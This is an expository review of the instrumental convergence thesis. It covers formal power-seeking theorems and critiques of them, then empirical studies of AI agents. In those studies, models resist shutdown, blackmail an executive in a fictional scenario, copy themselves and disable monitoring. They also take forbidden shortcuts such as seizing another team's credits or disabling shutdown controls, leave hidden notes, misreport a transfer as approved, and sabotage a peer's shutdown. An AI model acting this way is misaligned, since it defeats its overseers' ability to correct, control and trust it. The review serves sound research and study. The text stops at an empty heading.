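The example is a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit of energy, and burning a bit yields one unit but ruins the bit permanently. If the agent is indifferent to one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the agent does care about the region, it turns the bits into 1s or burns them until at most one 0 is left. In both cases, anyone living in the region who preferred a different pattern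 would not get it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the hope that a powerful AI would ignore Earth because space contains so much more energy. That abundance doesn't matter if the agent can take both, so someone who thinks it would leave us alone has to argue that Earth's resources are not worth collecting. The model also predicts that an agent will trade with people only while it gains more from trade than from taking what it wants.

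These theorems about resources assume an agent that maximises utility perfectly. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so its own survival is awkward to model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their results will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Their contribution is to make the conditions explicit, especially how little the agent has to care about a region before it takes resources there.

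### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real systems seldom find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that the tendency to keep options open does not require them. It depends instead on the decision procedure being *retargetable*, which means that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that each setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged in n ways that lead away from shutdown, and that no two of the rearranged settings are the same. Then at least n times as many settings lead away from shutdown as lead to it.

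In the warehouse, n is 3 for a patient robot. Six permutations favour shutdown, and each assigns the 4 to Off. Swapping that 4 with the reward of the depot, the workshop or the yard produces three permutations that favour staying on. This gives the full ratio of 18 to 6, whereas the single swap in the earlier proof guarantees only a tie.

The condition also covers an agent that picks an end state at random and one that learns by trial and error which action yields the most reward, but not one that presses the switch regardless of its rewards.

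Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. If an agent's reward depends on what is on the screen at step 1,000, most reward functions give it a reason to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out, so no reward for the items it could collect will teach it to leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better, is more retargetable.

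Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget. If trained agents also pursue internal goals, and different rewards produce different goals, then advanced reinforcement learning will train policies that seek power for most settings of the reward. They prove the counting result but offer this application to future AI as speculation.

Whether most goals favour keeping options open also depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose the character in the game will die unless it climbs down a ladder immediately, and it has four other moves. If its rewards attach to outcomes, it will usually climb down, because there is more to gain by living. If they attach to the moves themselves, one of the other four moves has the highest reward in four cases out of five, so the character usually dies. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that are rewarded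 for moves less worrying but also less useful.

### Three objections from Thorstad

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but his first objection, *premise shifting*, is that they establish a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe depends on. An agent can keep its options open, or avoid shutdown, without pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it does not explain why a system would try.

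The conjecture about resources is supposed to fill this gap, and Thorstad considers two arguments for it. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. But disempowering people may close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent that values its options need not value them above everything else. The second is that the theorems are already about power. But power in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is compatible with having a goal such as saving the whales.

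The objection works against anyone who treats the theorems as a proof that AI systems will take over, which Turner and colleagues say they are not. It is weaker as an argument that avoiding shutdown is harmless. People may want to switch off a system because they have found a fault in it, and a system that prevents this removes a safeguard even if it isn't trying to rule anyone. Turner argues in his dissertation that a system more intelligent than its operators would foresee their attempt to turn it off and prepare for it.

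This objection applies less to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorem is about taking resources. Thorstad (2024) replies in a longer working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that their result is about moral trade-offs. In the example with 100 and 130, the agent's choice depends on whether it values people's welfare at more or less than 30. If it values their welfare at much less, we have reason to worry, but that is an assumption about the agent's final goals, and the convergence thesis was supposed to give us reason to worry without any such assumption.

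The second objection, *threat durability*, is that the danger in the model may be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave.

Suppose the warehouse's switch now sends the robot to a Dreamland of nine states instead of turning it off. With the three rooms, the robot now has twelve places where it could remain. If all twelve have different rewards, each has the highest reward in an equal share of the permutations, so 9 of every 12 permutations favour Dreamland and 3 favour the rooms. The original count was 18 to 6 against shutdown, and the new one is 9 to 3 in favour of Dreamland, which is just as harmless as shutdown.

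A defender of the theorems can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. In that case, developers could make AI systems safe by building a Dreamland and telling the systems about it. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply more plausible, but it undermines the original argument. If nine nearly identical states should count as one, the number of states is not a reliable guide to what an agent will do, and little follows from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

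One way to avoid this problem is to count the features that an agent might care about instead of counting states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on how many keys, swords and other items the agent holds. If rewards depend only on features, nine states with the same features receive the same reward, so dividing Off into nine does not change the count. But the count then depends on someone's judgement about which features a future AI might care about, so a theorem based on it is less general than it first appeared.

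The third objection is the *motivational inertness* of permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. Thorstad describes an agent that assigns 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to any of seven other states. It will shut itself down, even though most permutations of its values would lead it to a different state. The number of such permutations is relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

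Thorstad doubts that it could. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, and he gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. These values also have 24 permutations. Helping her has the highest value in 6 of them, and a crime does in the other 18. The numbers are the same as for the robot, yet nobody would conclude that three in four people are likely to commit a crime against an old lady. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random.

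### What training leaves open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives each permutation equal weight, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others. Suppose training is nine times as likely to produce each of the 6 permutations that favour shutdown as each of the 18 that favour staying on. The odds are then 54 to 18 in favour of shutdown, so three robots in four turn themselves off. The theorem is still true, but using it to predict that a robot will stay on gives the wrong answer for most of the robots. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage bad power-seeking, but they do not prove this.

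Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the most direct defence in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that training shapes an agent's goals and ask how much it leaves undetermined. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. An agent that wants the coin therefore behaves the same in training as one that wants to reach the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

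Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue. It has never seen any of the states it can now reach, including shutdown. Its training rewards don't constrain the rewards for these states, so we can permute the rewards for these states without changing what the agent did in training. Each permutation of a compatible goal is therefore also compatible, so the counting argument applies again.

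If a sufficiently patient agent can reach n states and keep returning to them, then at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, ignoring ties, favour avoiding shutdown. For n = 3, this lower bound is 3/4, the same as the share for the robot. The agent in this model collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect another state's reward repeatedly, which gives it a further reason to stay on.

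This answers the claim that good training rewards are enough to determine an agent's goal. Krakovna and Kramar list the further assumptions needed to get from the count to a prediction. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random, with equal probability, from the compatible set. They also assume a finite model, rewards that are never negative, and a complete break between the new situation and the old ones.

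The random choice is the most doubtful of these. Someone who has learned to help old ladies in one town does not take a random attitude to them in another. If an AI generalises similarly, its training will affect how it values new states that resemble old ones, and equal weighting will be wrong. Developers can also include shutdown in training. Rearranging the reward for shutdown might then change what the agent should have done in training, so the proof would no longer apply. But an agent can generalise consistently and still learn something its designers did not intend, as happened in CoinRun. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how trained systems extend their goals to new situations, and counting possible goals cannot settle it.

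The philosophy paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about the whole family of theorems. It argues that results that rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's convergence thesis, because the thesis covers a wide range of both.

Some defenders argue that training could make matters worse than a random choice would. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. This argument would explain why training might fail to remove misaligned goals, but it assumes the system already has them and understands that people are supervising it.

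Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), relies on the general usefulness of power, not on a theorem about permutations. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that developers could, without great difficulty, train systems not to seek power in unintended ways. Humans may seek power because evolution often selected for it, but developers, unlike evolution, can try to prevent it.

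## Whether the thesis predicts what an agent will do

Even if nobody knows which goal a system has learned, we can ask what an agent with a randomly chosen goal would do. Two philosophers take this approach, Gallow (2024) in *Instrumental divergence* and Christian Tarsney in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* They use the general theory of expected utility instead of Markov decision processes, so their results don't depend on discount factors or on rewards that arrive step by step. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false. Tarsney concludes that it contains some truth, though perhaps not enough to predict much. Much of their disagreement comes from one assumption about what goals apply to.

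### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose final goals are unknown. Sia might want to calculate digits of pi or put the Nike logo on the moon. In his model, a *world* is a complete way things could turn out, including everything Sia does. Each world W has a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies Sia's desires. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

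The numbers for how much Sia likes each world come from a random draw that meets three conditions. Every world's number has the same average, so the draw favours no world in advance. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. The numbers are also independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another. Gallow bases this on the orthogonality thesis, reasoning that if intelligence doesn't favour any particular goal, the draw shouldn't either.

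An act counts as convergent if Sia chooses it from a menu of n acts with probability above 1/n. This is a low bar, since an act that Sia chooses 11% of the time from a menu of ten would count.

With only two acts on the menu, no act can pass. However elaborate the decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one act as the other. Biases appear when there are three or more. Suppose one act leads to a single known world, another leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, and another leads to any of four. If the numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act A has a standard deviation of

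σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W given the act. For these three acts, that gives σ, 0.71σ and 0.5σ. The act with four possible worlds gets an average of four random numbers, in which highs and lows partly cancel out, so it is seldom the best of the three and seldom the worst. Sia chooses the acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, which are also the figures in Gallow's own illustration. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance, but only slightly. Gallow also proves that no act on a menu of three ever has less than a 25% chance of being chosen.

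### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Two other biases appear when Sia makes a series of decisions. Suppose Sia can keep its desires or replace them, and must then choose between prizes a and b. The new desires would make it choose a, so replacing its desires leads to the world "replaced, a". If it keeps its current desires, it can have whichever it likes better of "kept, a" and "kept, b".

If Sia's present desires assign these worlds the values 5, 3 and 7, it will keep its desires and take b. It would replace its desires only if "replaced, a" had the highest of the three values. If all three values come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. This supports goal preservation, one item on Bostrom's list.

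For the same reason, Sia tends to make choices that lead to further choices. Suppose someone offers it ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If it refuses the first nine, it must take the last. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia prefers it to the other nine, so Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 9/10. This bias can be large, but we can't infer from it which prize Sia wants.

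Having more choices does not always make an agent more likely to survive. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If there are at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven possible plans, since it can plan to play any number of rounds from 0 to 10 before it leaves. Gallow assumes for this case that Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, so it plays at least once with a probability of 10/11. Its chance of surviving k rounds is (5/6)ᵏ, which averages about 47% across the eleven plans, so Sia will probably die even though it could have guaranteed its survival by leaving at the start.

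This is less surprising given that Sia's desires concern whole histories. When those desires are drawn at random, a history in which Sia dies is as likely to satisfy them as one in which it lives. The calculation leaves out the bias against chance, which would make the longer games less attractive.

### Why the biases fall short of catastrophe

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that existential catastrophe may be the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Gallow thinks these biases support that conclusion weakly at best. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Sia could likewise be biased towards exterminating humanity and still be very unlikely to do it.

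It is also unclear whether the biases point towards harming people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but they also create choices, since an agent that lives among others has more to decide. Goal preservation is more worrying. Gallow grants that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut it down so they can change its desires. But people might also help it get what it wants, and whether they are more of a help or a threat depends on the decision it faces.

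Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence will face, which limits his own conclusion too. He has shown that the argument for catastrophe is incomplete, but not that catastrophe is unlikely.

### Do similar worlds get similar scores?

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, one commenter objected that even if random desires are equally likely to favour any two plans, they may not be equally likely to favour any two first steps. In a simplified version of the commenter's example, Sia has a million steps in which to change a quantity that starts at zero. Each step can change it by 0.01, but if Sia spends the first step improving its technology, each later step can change it by 0.1. Random desires are equally likely to favour a given plan that starts with the improvement and a given plan that doesn't, yet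 nearly all the best plans could start with the improvement.

Whether randomly drawn desires favor improving technology first depends on whether similar worlds get similar scores. If the agent, Sia, wants a quantity to be as large as possible, it can reach 10,000 without the improvement and almost 100,000 with it, so it improves its technology first. It does the same if it wants the quantity to be as small as possible. But if each world's score is drawn independently, desires this orderly almost never occur. A world where the quantity ends at 7.31 and one where it ends at 7.32 get unrelated scores, and so do two histories that reach 7.31 by different routes. Every complete plan is then equally likely to be the best, so improving first has an advantage only if more plans start that way.

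Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes work against each other in such cases. More plans may begin with the improvement, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. He also asked his critics which probability distribution they would use instead.

The independence condition has the same weakness as the random choice of goal in Krakovna and Kramar's model, because a system that generalises will value similar worlds similarly. Another commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that the only distribution of goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that training produces, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is dangerous. That may be the best answer to Gallow's question, but it means giving up on predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about how people made it.

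### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney does not assume independence. He draws a utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes does not change the probability of the draw, the distribution does not rule out any region of possible utility functions, and complete indifference, where every outcome has the same utility, has a probability of zero. His positive results have to hold for every such distribution.

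The agent chooses between two positions, each of which leads to further choices or to a final outcome. A ranking of positions represents a convergent goal in one of three strengths:

- *weak*, if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one
- *strict*, if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position
- *absolute*, if it chooses the higher-ranked position with a probability of 1

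Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. He uses four ways of comparing the lotteries available in two positions.

| A position gives more power than another if it offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Absolute |
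| A relabelled copy of every lottery the other offers, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Strict |

Relabelling works much as it does in Turner and colleagues' theorems, so a position from which an agent can get tea counts as equal to one from which it can get coffee. An example of absolute convergence has three outcomes with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. One position gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, so its expected utility is 0.5. The other starts from the same lottery but lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. The agent can raise its expected utility to 0.6 by moving 0.1 from the worst outcome to the best. Any agent that isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes gains from this flexibility.

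Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is valuable by definition, but so are birthday candles that require no sacrifice, and nobody expects a superintelligence to use them. Tarsney answers that his results also bear on what an agent will risk, whereas an agent with no use for candles would take no risk to get them. If reaching the flexible position carries a probability p of ending up with the worst outcome instead, the agent should take the risk when (1 − p) × 0.6 is greater than 0.5, which is when p is below one in six.

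Survival fits the top row of the table, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option a destroyed agent has and usually more. Gaining information fits too, because an agent can ignore what it learns. But Tarsney concedes that real options seldom fit this pattern, since most choices rule out something that another choice would allow.

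### Positions that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still represent a convergent goal. A three-outcome version of his proof compares two positions, which we can call Veto and Boost. Veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Boost lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the other two with 1/5 each.

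| Agent | Expected utility of Veto | Expected utility of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses Veto because it mainly wants to avoid one bad outcome. The hard-to-please agent chooses Boost because it wants the best possible chance of its one good outcome. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which almost all agents are easy to please and another in which almost all are hard to please, so no ranking of the two positions predicts the choice under both distributions.

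One natural measure is the highest probability that the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every set. By this measure Veto scores 0.69 and Boost 0.65, but nearly all agents in a hard-to-please population would choose Boost. To predict the choice, we need to know something about the agents' goals, which the convergence thesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

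The thesis predicts behaviour better when the power on offer is absolute or close to it. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so it gives every agent its favourite outcome. Suppose the hard-to-please agent has Boost, with an expected utility of 0.6, and can instead make a bid for absolute power that leaves it with a utility of 0 if it fails. It should make the bid if the chance of success is above 60%. If success would bring only a 99% chance of its favourite outcome, the threshold rises to about 61%, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But the easy-to-please agent with Veto already expects a utility of 1, so it has nothing to gain from a bid.

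Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where no one has anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. In such a world, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do. His conclusion fits Bostrom's view that unlimited acquisition should be expected mainly from a singleton.

Defenders of the thesis often add that the drawbacks of power are smaller for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about the drawbacks for Sia is a claim about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown. This objection works for drawbacks such as boredom or lost privacy, but less well for the risk of failure, which depends on what an agent can do as well as on what it wants.

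In Tarsney's account, as in Turner and colleagues' model, an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

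### Where the two analyses part

Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and both represent ignorance of its goals by drawing them at random. They draw the goals differently, but the larger difference is in what the goals are about. Gallow's agents have goals about whole worlds, which include everything that happens, even the agent's own acts, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and different acts can lead to the same outcome.

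This explains why they disagree about survival. For Tarsney, an agent that survives and does nothing can get the same outcome as one that is destroyed, whereas Gallow treats these as different worlds, and Sia may prefer either. If acts never share a world, no act can offer every lottery that another offers, so the top two rows of Tarsney's table never apply, but the comparisons that allow relabelling still can. If we relabel "replaced, a" as "kept, a", keeping one's desires offers everything that replacing them does, plus b. Both analyses therefore favour keeping desires in that case.

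Gallow defends his choice by noting that an agent that loves calculating pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to disempower humanity. Tarsney accepts that agents could have preferences about their own acts, including an aversion to seeking power. In that case no goal would be absolutely convergent, because the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. He suggests, but has not proved, that weak and strict convergence may still hold, since someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it.

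### From random goals to a particular agent

Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that real systems will have random goals. Gallow assumes this for the sake of argument and calls for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have. Tarsney leaves open the possibility that trained agents may predictably avoid power, or have values good enough to make their power harmless. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

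As with the permutation count, training can reverse a bias that depends on how the desires are drawn. Suppose each of the three numbers in the choice about desires is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Sia then accepts new desires with probability 1/3. If training adds 0.5 to the number for "replaced, a", that probability rises to 19/24, or about 79%.

Tarsney's absolute result is harder to train away, because its proof doesn't assume that the agent's goals were drawn at random. It holds for any agent that maximises expected utility over outcomes and isn't indifferent between all of them. Changing which outcomes such an agent prefers will not stop it from preferring a position that widens its options in every direction at no cost. Training would have to make the agent care about how it gets power, or leave it so content with what it already expects that a small cost would deter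 it from seeking more.

The 79% figure is little help in proving that Sia will accept new desires, because it describes a population of possible agents, and the one people actually build may be among the other 21%. Disproving the convergence thesis would not help either, since an agent with no bias towards resisting could still resist. The proof has to show that this agent scores "replaced, a" higher than both alternatives. If the original scores all lie between 0 and 1, adding 0.5 to the score for "replaced, a" doesn't guarantee that, but adding more than 1 does. A proof about goals therefore needs a bound on what this particular agent values in every situation the proof covers.

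## Instrumental behaviour in current AI systems

Nobody can yet determine how a trained language model values every outcome by inspecting it, so researchers give the model a task, leave a forbidden way of completing it available, and watch whether the model uses it. These tests have involved shutdown scripts, cloud budgets and a fictional office affair. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of a real company, Hugging Face.

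### Telling causes apart

Behaviour is instrumental if an agent does it because it helps achieve another of the agent's goals. Suppose an agent disables a script that was about to shut it down. The log of its commands is consistent with several explanations. The agent may have disabled the script because shutdown would have stopped it from finishing its task. It may have had conflicting orders, to finish and to stop, and guessed wrongly which took priority. It may have been playing a part, because the prompt read like the opening of a story about a rogue machine. Or it may have taken the situation for a puzzle to solve by getting round the script.

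Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can state which instruction takes priority, replace the dramatic scenario with ordinary office work, and search the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests. They can also make the forbidden action useless, and an agent that took it because it helped it reach its goal should then stop.

It also matters whether an experiment measures what a model can do or what it tends to do. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs and to disable its monitoring in about 5% (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in under 1% of runs. Apollo describes these as tests of capability, so the percentages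 are a poor guide to how often o1 would do such things in ordinary use. The test suite *SchemeArena* (2026) separates the two questions, covering both what conditions lead agents to scheme unprompted and what lets them succeed when they have guidance.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. Thorstad (2026) describes it in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions.

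With no instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. When a user message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Adding that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2%.

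The position of the instruction also mattered. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, Grok 4 resisted in 97% of runs when the order to comply was in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions and should take priority over a user's message.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about priorities. They told three leading models that shutdown came first and that complying meant asking for the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance then disappeared completely, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. When the researchers asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to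 resist after the test as during it.

One of Palisade's findings seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chin reports that models resisted shutdown more when they were told they would never run again. The two results are compatible if permanence matters only when the instructions don't specify what takes priority. But they make it harder to attribute the resistance solely to the maths task.

If the models resisted shutdown in order to finish the problems, their resistance is fairly good evidence for instrumental convergence but weak evidence for a survival instinct. Omohundro's chess robot also resists only because it can't play while unplugged. People disagree about how reassuring it is that the remedy is an instruction about shutdown. The hopeful view is that developers who can set a model's priorities in plain words can also forbid any action they would object to if they fully understood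 it. The other view is that the instruction blocks one means to the model's goal but leaves the reasoning that led to it intact, so the model may find another means that nobody thought to forbid.

Thorstad gives four reasons why the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe. The models could not have done serious harm, the evidence comes from one study of one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it. The first two are hard to dispute. The third holds only for runs in which the models were instructed to comply, because the three most capable models all usually resisted without that instruction.

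### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, giving each an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Chin notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and that telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

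Claude blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test, which counts against the view that it was only playing the villain's role that this scenario strongly suggests. Anthropic later trained Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories' part in this improvement suggests that Claude blackmailed partly because of its idea of how an AI behaves. Newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test, but Chin adds that Anthropic has since found other troubling behaviour in tests of its agents, including secret tampering with code.

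### Seven office jobs

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* to avoid both drama and ambiguity. The agents do routine computer work in a folder of policies, logs and tools. Each task has an official route and a shortcut that the agent has to discover for itself because the prompt never mentions it.

| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
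| Get a ledger to pass an audit | Reconcile the accounts | Make a transfer into a restricted reserve |
| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Scale services down, ask for an extension | Take another team's credits |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account, ask for more quota | Use an account with higher privileges |
| Continue a software rollout | Pause if maintenance blocks it | Override the maintenance controls |
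| Save a training run before a cost cut-off | Export the work, ask for an extension | Disable the cost controls |
| Finish an analysis before the machine closes down | Submit it in time, ask for an extension | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over | Use the internal handover queue | Leave hidden notes for later sessions |

Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the files for signs of the shortcut, which avoids relying on a model's account of its own reasons. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including two cases added after manual review.

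Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 66.3% of these cases, with rates of about 17% each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three tasks, on the cloud budget, the rollout and the analysis, accounted for 84.9% of the cases.

The eight conditions help identify the cause. Each covers 210 runs, and the counts below follow from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

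| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. In the baseline, agents could nearly always finish by the official route, so they gained little from the shortcut. When that route was blocked, agents that obeyed the rules usually could not finish the work.

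The cleanest comparison is between the two conditions that permit the shortcut, because the rules are the same in both. Agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, as we would expect if they used it because it was useful. Neither a misunderstood order nor a tendency to role-play as a rogue agent explains this difference well.

The headline figure of 5.1% includes permitted shortcuts, but excluding the two conditions that allowed them changes it only slightly, to 5.4% (68 out of 1,260). Leaving out the blocked route changes the overall rate more, lowering it to 3.3%. The 5.1% is an average over conditions that the researchers chose, so it does not estimate the chance that an agent at work will break a rule.

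In one blocked run, scaling services down left a budget 500 credits short, and company policy required the finance department to approve any transfer between teams. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. In a different run, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

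Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three AI models review all 86 cases. The review confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those the agent had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant limits. Ignorance of the rules is therefore an unlikely explanation for most cases, although opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it, and no human has validated the review. Agents clearly mentioned a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and in 10 of those they took no shortcut. Others may have suspected a test without writing it down.

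In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models attempted three of the tasks with the official route blocked, and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder to report obstacles, a clearer rule in the prompt, or an approved way to record that the work could not go ahead each reduced this to 4 of 18. With these changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped taking shortcuts, but Gemini 3 Flash still took them in at least a third of its runs. One agent reversed a transfer because the rules forbade it, then decided that the other team's credits counted as internal and moved them again.

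A user gave each agent its goal, which lasted only as long as the task. The benchmark therefore supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, in which some current models will break a rule when they cannot complete the task any other way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no good evidence of long-term planning against users.

### Scheming and solidarity

*Scheming* usually means pursuing a goal covertly against the wishes of the people in charge. In March 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues published a study of how readily agents scheme when realistic situations give them a chance to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that the study found low rates of scheming in realistic conditions, but that these rates were highly sensitive to prompt snippets encouraging the agent to act independently. The study's percentages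 are not comparable with those in *Instrumental Choices*, which counts shortcuts whether or not they are covert.

Less ordinary set-ups can produce much higher rates. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a news report from 1 October, describes an experiment in which researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford put agents in charge of another AI system and told them to switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases. *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian report on the same study, adds that sabotage became more common when more agents were involved and when the shutdown was more permanent.

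Some of these agents gave ethical reasons, and one compared the shutdown to killing. If the agents meant this, they were protecting their partner for its own sake, which is a final goal rather than an instrumental one. The person trying to switch off the system faces the same problem either way, but the remedy would differ. Making the partner useless to an agent's task removes an instrumental reason to protect it, but not a moral one.

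### Swapping roles

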